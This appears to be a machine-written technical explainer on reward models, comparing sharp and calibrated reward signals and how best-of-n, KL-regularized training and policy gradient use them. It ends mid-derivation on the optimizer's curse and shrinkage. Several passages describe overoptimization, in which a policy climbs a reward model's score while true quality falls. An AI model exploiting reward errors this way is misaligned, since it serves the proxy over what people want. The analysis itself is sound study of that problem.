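# Sharp versus accurate reward signals and what optimizers do with each

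## What it means for a reward signal to be sharp, and to be accurate

A reward signal is a number attached to an option, which a procedure uses to decide which options to favour. Language models in training get such numbers for their answers. Predicted click rates play much the same role in advertising auctions, as does predicted engagement in social feeds. In each case, people use the score as a stand-in for a quality they want but can't easily measure directly.

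The sharpness of a reward signal is how far apart it scores the options being compared. A signal is calibrated if its scores match outcomes, so that options scored 0.7 have an average outcome of 0.7. A signal can have either property without the other. Weather forecasters worked this out decades ago, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. Unlike a weather forecast, a reward signal affects what it scores, because a language model in training changes its answers until the scores go up.

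### Learning a score from comparisons

For language models the score usually comes from a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. People find it hard to say whether an answer deserves 6.1 or 6.4, and much easier to say which of two answers they prefer, so developers collect comparisons. They then fit scores to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also suits the ranking of sports teams:

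P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and the sigmoid σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a predicted win rate of 50%, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. For each comparison in the data, the training penalty is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), so a confident wrong prediction gets a large penalty. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes training as adjusting the scores until the predicted win rates match those among human annotators.

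Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions behind using the Bradley-Terry model this way. Every answer has a fixed true utility. Each annotator sees that utility through a personal bias and picks whichever answer looks better. The difference between an annotator's biases on the two answers follows a logistic distribution (a Gaussian would give a different model). They also point out that reward models have few comparisons per answer. In one public arena where people vote on chatbot responses, 130 models had been compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. An answer in a reward model's training set is typically compared with only one other answer, once. That is too little data to score the answer by counting wins, so the reward model has to predict its score from features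 of the text.

A Bradley-Terry model's predictions depend only on the gaps between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, which is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading a single score as a probability. The size of the gaps does matter, because doubling them all turns a predicted 73% chance that one answer is preferred into 88%, and that prediction can be checked against annotators' votes. A single score from an outcome reward model can be read as a probability. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers train these models on answers individually labeled correct or incorrect, and that the output is an estimated probability that the answer is correct.

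Once training is over, the reward model usually stays fixed while something else changes to raise its scores. This is what "optimizing against" a reward model means. The simplest method is best-of-n: sample n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Other methods alter the model that writes the answers, which the literature calls the policy and treats as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Policy-gradient training raises the probability of answers that score above the policy's average and lowers that of the others. (GRPO, a common variant, compares each answer with others to the same prompt, and usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.) Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the standard objective in this form:

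expected score − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. The divergence also measures how strong the optimization has been. The objective does not include the true reward, meaning the quality people actually want. With enough optimization, the score can keep rising while the true reward stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

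### Four answers and three signals

Suppose a policy responds to a prompt with one of four answers, each equally likely. Let an answer's true quality be the chance that a user is satisfied with it, and let the four qualities be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Signals D, S and T score the answers as follows.

| | D | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the 0.2 answer | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Score of the 0.4 answer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
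| Score of the 0.6 answer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Score of the 0.8 answer | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Variance of the scores | 0.04 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| Pairs in the right order (of 6) | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Tied pairs | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs in the wrong order | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The usual measure of sharpness in training is reward variance, the variance in scores across answers sampled from a given policy on one prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently sampled answers, so it measures separation. By this measure, S and T are equally sharp, and both are far sharper than D.

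Reward variance depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10 raises the variance a hundredfold without making the signal more informative, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Variance also depends on the policy being scored. For a weaker policy that gives only the 0.2 and 0.4 answers, in equal shares, D has a variance of zero and S has a variance of 0.0225.

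Ranking accuracy is the share of answer pairs that a signal puts in the right order, regardless of how far apart their scores are. If the scores of S were compressed to 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, its ranking accuracy would still be 100%, but its variance would fall to 0.000125. Razin and colleagues count a tie as a miss whenever the true qualities differ, which gives S 100%, T 83% and D 67%. If a tie earned half credit, D would match T at 83%, even though D never puts a worse answer above a better one and T does so with the top two answers.

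The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average absolute gap between mean score and mean outcome across bins of options with similar scores, weighted by the number of options in each bin. The two answers that D scores at 0.3 have an average quality of 0.3, and the two it scores at 0.7 average 0.7, so D's ECE is zero. The scores of S differ from the answers' quality by 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and those of T by 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1.

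These figures use one bin for each distinct score. With only two bins, split at 0.5, S and T both come out at 0.15 and the measurement no longer shows the swap at the top. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) mentions this sensitivity to binning. It also points out that when a model spreads its probability over very many possible outcomes, every gap is tiny, so the ECE is near zero almost regardless of how well calibrated the model is.

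D is perfectly accurate if "accurate" means that the scores are right, but mediocre if it means that the order is right. S is perfect on order but not on scores. In papers on reward models, "accuracy" mostly refers to order. In weather forecasting, the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research defines accuracy as the level of agreement between forecast and truth, which covers both order and scores. It is safer to say "ranking accuracy" for order and "calibration" for the match between scores and outcomes.

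In trained reward models, ranking accuracy and calibration tend to improve together, which may be why people confuse them. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports both for three models on the benchmark RewardBench. Across the three, ranking accuracy rises from 69.6% to 81.0% to 90.9%, and expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 26.7% to 10.6% to 5.2%. Thies and colleagues studied a larger set of Bradley-Terry reward models on the successor benchmark, where the task is to pick the best of four candidate answers to each prompt. Calibration correlated strongly but not perfectly with the benchmark score. The correlation was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in those categories because a small slip ruins an answer.

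### What forecasters mean by a good forecast

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) uses an old example to show that calibration is not enough. Suppose it rains every other day. One forecaster announces 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the dry ones, and another announces 50% every day. Both are calibrated, since it rains on half of the days with a 50% forecast, but only the first is useful. A forecaster with no knowledge of meteorology can also follow a known procedure that guarantees calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does.

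The Brier score separates the two forecasters. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none), so lower is better: 0 for the useful forecaster, 0.25 for the useless one. And it splits exactly into two parts:

Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

A forecaster in effect sorts days into bins and labels each bin with a probability of rain. The calibration score is the average squared gap between a bin's label and how often it rained on the days in that bin. The refinement score is the variance of the weather within the bins, so it is low when each bin holds similar days, and it does not depend on the labels. A forecaster who announces 75% on the rainy days and 25% on the dry ones has a perfect refinement score of 0 and a calibration score of 1/16.

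The Brier score is a "proper" score, meaning that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score splits in this way. The logarithmic score is also proper, and the Bradley-Terry penalty is the logarithmic score of a predicted preference. Reward-model training therefore pushes toward both calibration and refinement, at least for annotators' preferences on the training pairs.

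Treating "the user is satisfied" as the event, the split for the three signals is easy to work out.

| | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| S | 0.025 | 0.20 | 0.225 |
| T | 0.055 | 0.20 | 0.255 |

D scores best, although S orders all the answers correctly and D leaves two pairs tied. T gets five of the six pairs in the right order, but does worse than a signal that gives every answer 0.5, which would score 0.25. One can compute D's scores from S's by merging the bottom two and the top two, so S is at least as informative as D in Bröcker's sense. He notes that when forecasts are unreliable, a proper score can still favor the less informative one, because poor reliability can outweigh better information.

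S and T have the same refinement score because both put each answer in its own bin. Forecasters would count the swap in T as a labelling error, and so as a failure of calibration. With a good enough record of outcomes, one could make T perfect by relabelling 1 as 0.6 and 0.7 as 0.8. But the usual repair methods never reverse the order of the scores. Isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing curve from scores to outcomes, would turn S into the true qualities but could only merge T's top two answers into a tie at 0.7. "Miscalibrated" can therefore mean that the spread is exaggerated, which leaves the order alone, or that the order is wrong. An optimizer that responds only to order will treat these two errors very differently.

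Relabelling D's scores can't make them finer, because they take only two values and any function of them takes at most two. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) describes this kind of loss, where a score discards information about the case, as invisible to calibration curves. D's coarse, calibrated scores leave some answers tied but never rank a worse answer above a better one. T's scores separate all the answers but put some in the wrong order, so anyone who trusts them will prefer the 0.6 answer to the 0.8 answer with some confidence.

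### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argued that forecasters should maximize sharpness subject to calibration. In their usage, calibration is a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, whereas sharpness depends on the forecasts alone, so a forecast can be sharp and wrong. Older writers used "sharpness" for the refinement part of the score, according to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021).

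They motivated the maxim with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a number μ, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew μ and issued that distribution as its forecast. A "climatological" forecaster ignored μ and always issued the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. Two more forecasters had deliberate biases. A standard calibration check is a histogram of where outcomes fall within the forecast distributions, which should be flat for an ideal forecaster. It was essentially flat for all four. The maxim is to choose the sharpest forecaster among those that pass such a check.

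A calibrated score is the average true quality of the answers that share it. Averaging cannot increase spread, so a calibrated signal's variance cannot exceed that of the true qualities, which is 0.05 for the four answers. D has a variance of 0.04. S and T each have a variance of 0.145, nearly three times the limit, which is enough to prove that they are miscalibrated.

A forecaster following the maxim would choose D over S. Someone who only wants the best of the four answers would choose S, which puts the 0.8 answer alone at the top. Sun and colleagues take a position close to the second, arguing that a reward model only needs to rank answers in the same order as the true reward, because its purpose is to identify the good answer. Whether they are right depends on the optimizer, since some optimizers also use the sizes of the gaps between rewards.

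Improving calibration alone can make a classifier much less accurate. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a form of histogram binning that earlier work had praised for its low calibration error. The method replaces all of an image classifier's predictions within a bin with a single number for each class. Averaged over seven classifiers on CIFAR-100, a test with 100 kinds of image, it cut the miscalibration part of the Brier score from 0.039 to 0.003 (in hundredths). But the part that measures discrimination between classes, where higher is better, fell from 0.702 to 0.128, and the share of images classified correctly fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. A smoothed isotonic regression improved calibration by much less and kept accuracy at 77.3%. These are classifiers, not reward models, but the method made their scores more like D, and anyone looking only at calibration would have counted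 that as a success.

### Calibrated on which options?

D is calibrated for a policy that gives the four answers equally often. If the policy changes to give the answer of quality 0.6 three times as often as the answer of quality 0.8, the answers that D scores at 0.7 have an average quality of 0.65. D is then overconfident, even though its scores haven't changed. Calibration is always relative to a population of options, and both optimization and picking the top scorer change that population.

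Errors can also cancel out across a population. Thies and colleagues describe a weather service that forecasts a 30% chance of rain in two kinds of situation. If it rains 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other, the 30% forecasts are calibrated overall but wrong in each situation. For this reason, the forecast-verification group recommends splitting the data by season, region or intensity, provided that enough cases remain in each part.

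Reward models are often evaluated on a different population of answers from the one that matters. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), researchers commonly compute ECE on predicted preference probabilities, so a good ECE means that the model predicts annotators' choices well on a particular set of pairs. A score of 0.7 on a new answer does not necessarily mean a 70% chance that the user will be satisfied. Ranking accuracy has the same weakness. Razin and colleagues point out that benchmarks measure it on a fixed collection of answers, often written by other models, while in training the reward model scores only what the current policy produces.

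## Theory: which features of a reward each optimizer responds to

D leaves its two best answers tied, and T ranks the wrong one of them first. How much either fault matters depends on how the optimizer uses the scores. We can compare optimizers by which changes to the scores leave their results unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) builds a general framework on this idea. It defines two reward functions as equivalent for a given use if they produce the same output in that use. A data source is good enough for that use if any two reward functions that can't be distinguished from the data are equivalent for it.

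### Best-of-n uses only the order

Best-of-n looks for the highest of n scores and ignores everything else about them. Doubling every score, or squashing them all into a narrow band, makes no difference as long as the order stays the same. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give the exact formula. Let u be an answer's quantile, meaning the share of the policy's answers that score lower, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of the answers at that quantile. Then:

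expected true quality = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

The scores affect the result only through u. As n grows, the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1. At n = 64, nearly half of it lies above the 99th percentile, so the result depends heavily on how well the reward model orders the top 1% of answers and hardly at all on how it orders the bottom half.

Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that ranks perfectly is always optimal for best-of-n. It selects the truly best of any n answers, so no other reward model can do better with the same answers. The compressed version of S, with scores from 0.50 to 0.53, therefore works as well for best-of-n as S or the true qualities would.

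For the four equally likely answers, with ties broken at random, the expected true quality of the selected answer is:

| n | S | D | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.723 | 0.675 | 0.638 |
| 16 | 0.798 | 0.700 | 0.602 |

With two samples, D and T do equally well, because D guesses on two close pairs and T is wrong about one. From three samples onward, D is ahead. T peaks at n = 4 and then gets worse, because more samples are more likely to include the overrated 0.6 answer. This is a small example of overoptimization, since the winning score keeps rising as T's results get worse.

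### KL-regularized training uses the gaps

The policy that maximizes the standard training objective has a simple form. With β for the weight on the KL penalty (written λ earlier), it is:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(score/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation. Fix a prompt, and write p for an answer's new probability, p₀ for its starting probability and r for its score. The task is to maximize Σ p·r − β Σ p·log(p/p₀) while keeping the probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each p to zero gives

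r − β(log(p/p₀) + 1) + constant = 0

and therefore log p = log p₀ + r/β + another constant. The constant is the same for every answer, so it only rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Physicists have long known this as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists derived versions of it in the 2000s, and researchers fine-tuning language models later rediscovered much of this independently.

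For any two answers, the formula multiplies the starting ratio of their probabilities by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their scores. Adding 5 to every score therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Most other changes to the scores also alter the probabilities, even when they preserve the ranking of the answers. At β = 0.1, starting from equal probabilities, S raises the expected true quality from 0.5 to 0.790, while the compressed version of S raises it only to 0.525.

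The difference fades as β approaches zero, because the top-scoring answer eventually gets all the probability, however small its lead. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) proves a version of this for nearly continuous scores. Within a family of transformations of the score's quantile, the KL divergence between the optimal policies under any two transformations shrinks in proportion to β.

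Best-of-n ignores the size of the gaps between scores only because it always takes the top scorer. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a variant in which the size matters. This variant samples n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of its score divided by a temperature. As n grows, the result approaches the exponential formula above, and if the rewards are bounded, the relative shortfall in expected reward falls at least as fast as 1/n.

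### Thresholds and auctions use the scores themselves

Suppose a system shows an answer only if its score is at least 0.6. Adding 0.2 to every score, which doesn't affect best-of-n or the KL-regularized optimum, could let bad answers through. The compressed version of S would block all four answers, even though it ranks them perfectly.

An advertising auction that ranks ads by bid times predicted click rate has the same dependence. Treat the four options as ads, with their qualities as (unrealistically high) click rates. An ad with a click rate of 0.2 and a bid of $4 per click is worth $0.80 per showing, and one with a click rate of 0.6 and a bid of $1 is worth $0.60. Using S, the auction values them at $0 and $0.70 and picks the wrong ad. An ad that S scores at 0 can't win with any bid. Using D, the auction values them at $1.20 and $0.70 and picks the right one. D can also lead to the wrong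 choice, for example if the $4 bidder is replaced by a $2 bidder with a click rate of 0.4. But its estimates are right on average within each group of ads with the same score, which is what someone setting a budget or a price needs.

The framework of Skalse and colleagues shows what comparison data can support. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, unlimited comparisons determine the scores up to an added constant. That is enough for best-of-n and for KL-regularized training, but not for a fixed score threshold. The information about the size of the gaps between scores comes from annotators' disagreement on close pairs. If annotators always chose the better answer, comparisons would reveal only the order, which is enough for best-of-n but not for the other two.

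### Optimizing D, S and T

Here is the expected true quality under the KL-regularized optimum, again with equal starting probabilities.

| β | S | D | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.582 | 0.539 | 0.562 |
| 0.5 | 0.650 | 0.576 | 0.603 |
| 0.25 | 0.731 | 0.633 | 0.630 |
| 0.1 | 0.790 | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| Limit as β → 0 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.600 |

When a strong penalty keeps optimization weak, T, the sharp but wrong signal, beats D, the coarse but calibrated one. T's scores are further apart, so the optimizer moves probability away from the two bad answers faster, and T's mistake about the top two does little harm. At β = 1, the 0.6 answer gets only 1.35 times the probability of the 0.8 answer under T, but at β = 0.1 it gets 20 times as much. As the penalty weakens, D overtakes T at a β of about 0.26. Soon afterwards, true quality under T peaks at 0.630 and starts to fall, although the expected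 score keeps climbing toward 1.

But T's lead over D under weak optimization comes entirely from the size of its scores. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β, so a signal with a wider spread produces more optimization at the same β. Comparing the signals at equal KL divergence is fairer, and by that measure D is ahead of T from the start. At β = 1, T has moved the policy by a KL divergence of 0.069 and reaches 0.562. D moves it equally far at a β of about 0.52, where it reaches 0.573. At a KL divergence of 0.5, S reaches 0.710, D reaches 0.681 and T reaches 0.626.

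The location of the mistake also matters a lot. Suppose a signal scored the answers like S, but with the bottom two swapped instead of the top two. It would have the same reward variance as T and the same ranking accuracy, but strong optimization against it would reach 0.8, well above D. Likewise, D does well only because its top group is good. Optimizing a calibrated signal that gave all four answers 0.5 would never improve on 0.5.

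The example leaves out things that matter in practice. It has one prompt and four answers, all equally likely at the start, whereas a language model in training can find answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. The formula also gives the end point of training but not how long it takes to get there, which depends partly on reward variance.

### Policy gradient depends on reward variance

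In the simplest kind of policy, every answer has its own adjustable parameter, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Under policy-gradient training each logit changes at this rate:

rate = probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, every bracket is close to zero and the policy barely changes, even if the scores rank those answers correctly. For the equal-probability policy above, the average score initially rises at exactly one quarter of the reward variance. True quality initially rises 1.75 times as fast under T as under D, and 2.1 times as fast under S.

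Razin and colleagues prove a general version. Let V be the variance of the reward model's scores under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the expected reward by any fixed amount is at least

constant × V^(−1/3)

This holds whether one measures progress by the reward model or by the true reward, and with or without a KL penalty. The constant depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum length of an answer and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. The proof shows that low variance makes both the initial gradient and the higher derivatives small. It needs the second result because a gradient that starts out small could otherwise grow quickly during training.

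The bound is a minimum, and the real delay can be much longer. Compressing S cuts its variance by a factor of 1,160, which raises the minimum time by a factor of about 10. But in the simple policy above, true quality would initially rise about 34 times more slowly.

An obvious remedy is to multiply all the scores by a large number. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, this would speed up training in proportion. Real training estimates the gradient from a sample of answers, however, and when the variance is low, sampling noise can swamp the estimate. Multiplying the scores amplifies the noise along with the signal. Razin and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments and found that it did not change the trends. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a related rescaling, done separately for each prompt.)

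Their second theorem shows that for any starting policy, there is a reward model with perfect ranking accuracy under which the true reward takes arbitrarily long to improve, and another that ranks almost every pair wrong but under which it improves quickly. The first model gives nearly identical scores to every answer the policy is at all likely to produce. The second scores one good answer far above all the others and ranks the rest in the wrong order. If there are N possible answers, its ranking accuracy is at most 2/N, which is 0.2% for a thousand answers. Training with it takes time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting probability of the good answer, provided that the KL penalty is small.

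The bad ranker puts a good answer at the top, and its errors are all about answers that training will abandon anyway, so this example isn't a case for choosing sharp, inaccurate rewards over dull, accurate ones. T ranks answers far more accurately, but its one error is at the top. Razin and colleagues also stress that the theorem doesn't make accurate reward models bad for training. The fuller version of the theorem shows that at almost any level of ranking accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. The researchers add that less accurate models are usually more prone to overoptimization if training goes on for long enough, so a sharp but inaccurate model has an advantage mainly in short runs.

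The third theorem is that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose A and B are both good answers, and one reward model gives a high score only to A while another gives a high score only to B. A policy that already produces A fairly often, and B almost never, learns quickly from the first model. It gets nearly constant scores from the second, so it can take arbitrarily long to improve. The reverse is true for a policy that produces B fairly often and A almost never. Both policies in the theorem start with the same average quality, so the difference isn't due to one being more capable. Similarly, the weaker policy that gives only the 0.2 and 0.4 answers learns nothing from D.

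All three theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. The lower bound on training time covers ordinary language models, which produce text one token at a time. The other two theorems cover only "tabular" policies, where each answer has its own logit and learning about one answer does not carry over to similar ones. If the network became much more responsive to its parameters during training, that could offset low variance and weaken the lower bound, but the training runs of Razin and colleagues suggest that this doesn't happen in practice.

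### Errors that help and errors that trap

Reward variance at the start of training does not fully explain a reward's effect on training either. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that individual scoring errors can be harmful, benign or even beneficial in policy-gradient training. Their theory uses a single prompt and exact gradients, with a somewhat more general policy in which answers can share features.

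The familiar harmful reward error is scoring a bad answer higher than the best one. With enough training, the policy moves to the bad answer.

An error is usually benign if the wrong score is below the policy's average score at the start of training. The average only goes up during training, so the answer stays below it and generally doesn't gain probability. The exception is when the underrated answer is the best one. Errors on very unlikely answers are also benign, because each answer's influence on training is proportional to its probability. However, this is guaranteed only if the misjudged answers start with a low enough probability, and that threshold falls exponentially as the training run gets longer.

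Suppose a bad answer starts with a probability of one in a million, and the reward model scores it one point above every other answer. It would barely affect a short policy-gradient run, but at the KL-regularized optimum it has over half of the probability once β falls below about 0.07.

The beneficial error is scoring a mediocre answer too low. Shang and colleagues show why with a small simulation. The best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1 each. The starting policy gives the mediocre answer a probability of 50%, the best answer 5%, and each bad answer 15%, so the average reward is 0. If training uses the true reward, the mediocre answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the best answer's at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The mediocre answer gains probability, and the best answer's probability falls at first. Once the mediocre answer has nearly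 all the probability, almost every sampled score is 0.8, so the scores have little variance and training stalls.

Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average drops to −0.9, only the best answer scores above it, and the policy moves directly toward that answer. In the simulations, the stall under the true reward was longer when the best answer was rarer at the start. The theorem implies that the gap in training time can be arbitrarily large. If p is the starting probability of the best answer, training takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13) with the true reward and at most on the order of 1/p with the wrong one. These exponents are close, so the guaranteed advantage grows slowly as p shrinks. Ignoring constants, it is only about threefold when p is one in a million.

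Based on starting variance, we would have predicted the opposite result, since in this example it is 0.82 under the true reward and only 0.19 under the helpful wrong one. Shang and colleagues make the same point about their theorem in general. The true reward has the higher variance at the start, and the trouble comes later, when that variance collapses because a signal that is sharp for the starting policy can go flat as the policy changes.

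The same error greatly hurts best-of-n. With four samples from the starting policy, the true reward selects an answer worth 0.76 on average. The reward that marks down the mediocre answer selects one worth 0.14, because the best answer usually isn't among the four and the reward doesn't separate the mediocre answer from the bad ones. No error can help best-of-n, because a perfect ranking is optimal for it. So whether a scoring error is harmful depends on which optimizer uses the score.

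Giving a middling score to a bad answer can stall training, even if the score is too low for the policy to settle on that answer in the end. If the features of the bad answer and the best answer point in opposing directions, the stall lasts longer and the policy may never reach the best answer. If the features are similar, learning the bad answer can help, and if they are extremely similar, the policy may need the middling score to reach the best answer at all.

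Shang and colleagues used these categories to design metrics for evaluating reward models and to study whether an answer that meets only some of the requirements should get partial credit. They added the same two formatting instructions to 4,000 ordinary prompts and trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on them with GRPO. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. If the aim is to follow both, the pass-or-fail reward is exactly right, but it doesn't distinguish following one instruction from following neither. Partial credit makes that distinction but overrates answers that follow only one.

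One pair of instructions required the response to start with a verb and each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. Before training, the model was much more likely to follow one of these instructions than the other. It learned only the easier one with partial credit, but could learn both with the pass-or-fail reward. Another pair required the response to include exactly 13 numbers and put each word on a new line. The model was about equally likely to follow either of these before training, and both rewards worked. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

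This is evidence that partial credit can trap training, but it is weaker than it first looks. The pass-or-fail reward succeeded in only about half of the runs on the hard pair. In the rest, the model learned neither instruction because it rarely produced an answer that followed both, so it had little to learn from. Small differences in GPU calculations changed the outcome even when the random seed was fixed. Shang and colleagues also chose which pairs to report, as examples of typical behaviors, and partial credit did better on some of them. When the instructions were to start with a verb and to count from 10 to 50 printing only multiples of 7, partial credit taught both and the pass-or-fail reward failed. The researchers also cite work where fully correct answers were almost absent at the start, and training with partial credit before switching to pass-or-fail did better than using pass-or-fail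 throughout.

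## Theory: what happens to scoring errors when the top scorer is chosen

Signals D, S and T had fixed errors, but a trained reward model's errors depend partly on which comparisons happened to be in its training sample. An optimizer that picks the highest-scoring option tends to pick one whose error is positive. So even when each option's score is unbiased, the winner's score overstates its true value on average.

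### The optimizer's curse

*Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) illustrates this with two ads that both have a true click rate of 0.5. A model estimates the two rates independently, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, so both are unbiased. But the system picks the ad with the higher estimate, which is 0.4 only if both estimates are 0.4. That happens a quarter of the time, so the winner's estimate averages ¾ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0.4 = 0.55, while its true click rate is 0.5.

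Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, a name from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that it is general. Write v for an option's true value and e for its unbiased estimate. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

e(w) − v(w) ≥ e(w) − v(b) ≥ e(b) − v(b)

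The left inequality holds because v(b) is at least v(w), and the right one because e(w) is at least e(b). The last expression averages to zero because the estimate of b is unbiased and which option is b doesn't depend on the estimates. So on average the winner's estimate is never too low, and it is too high whenever the wrong option might be picked.

The overestimate grows with the number of options. If all the true values are equal and the errors are independent and normal, it is 0.56 standard deviations of the error for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. It shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In 2007 they corrected a simulation error that had made the overestimate look too small. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, not the 0.22 they had published.

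Errors that the options share do less harm. If Fan and colleagues' model always got both ads wrong in the same direction, the winner's estimate would average exactly 0.5. So the errors to worry about in a reward model are those that differ between answers to the same prompt.

Unbiased scores can mislead because they are not necessarily calibrated. Estimates are unbiased if, for a given true value, they average to that value. They are calibrated if, for a given estimate, the true values average to that estimate. The estimates in the example are unbiased but miscalibrated, because ads with an estimate of 0.6 have a true rate of 0.5. The calibrated estimate would be 0.5 for both ads.

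### Shrinking the estimates

Suppose the options' true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and each estimate adds independent normal noise with variance 1. The estimates then have variance 2, twice that of the true values, so they can't be calibrated.

| Number of options | Winner's estimate | Winner's true value | True value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
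| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The winner's true value is always half of its estimate, because half of the variance in the estimates is noise. In general, when the true values average zero, the best guess is

estimate × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of noise)

Halving every estimate, which statisticians call shrinkage, makes the winner's estimated score match its true value on average but doesn't change which option wins. It therefore has no effect on best-of-n, and in KL-regularized training it acts like doubling β. It would help if the scores were used in a threshold or an auction. The difference between the last two columns is the value lost by picking the wrong option, and no rescaling can recover it.

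Shrinkage can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. An estimate of 3 with noise variance 3 shrinks to 0.75. An estimate of 2 with noise variance 0.5 shrinks to 1.33, so it is the better choice despite its lower raw score. A reward model's scores are probably noisiest for answers unlike those in its training data. Correct shrinkage would then lower the scores of unfamiliar answers the most, which is also the idea behind pessimistic selection rules.

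*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds a short proof that shrinkage never makes choices worse on average. Given all the estimates, an option's expected true value is by definition its shrunken estimate. The option with the highest shrunken estimate therefore has at least as high an expected true value as the option with the highest raw estimate. The proof assumes that the decision maker knows how the true values and the noise are distributed. Someone who thought that the noise variance was 1/3 would multiply by 3/4 instead of 1/2, expect 2.66 from the top-scoring option out of 100, and get 1.77. Ben-Haim also asks where the distributions are supposed to come from.

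Fan and colleagues estimate the noise by retraining the model with different random seeds or resampled data. Their multiplier is roughly

1 − (average variance of a prediction across retrainings) / (variance of the predictions across ads)

In the normal example, this would be 1 − 1/2. The same multiplier applies to every ad, so the ranking doesn't change. The method assumes that the model is right on average across retrainings. If every retrained reward model overrates long answers, their scores will agree, and the calculation will count the shared error as part of the true value.

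Another remedy needs no assumptions about the distributions. If each option has two independent, unbiased estimates, one can choose the winner using the first and report the winner's second estimate. The reported number is then right on average, although the choice is no better. For reward models, this means scoring the winning answer with a second model that was not used to pick it, and it works only if the two models' errors are unrelated. Fan and colleagues reject the approach for large advertising systems because it would double the cost of serving.

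### When calibration survives selection

After shrinkage, the scores in the normal example are calibrated, and they stay calibrated for the top scorer. Not every kind of selection preserves calibration. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact condition under which selection does.

Take all the options that have a particular score. Let R be the outcome minus the score, so that R is positive when the score was too low, and let A be 1 for options that survive the selection and 0 for the rest. The product RA equals R for survivors and zero otherwise, so

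E[RA] = P(A = 1) × E[R | A = 1]

The definition of covariance gives

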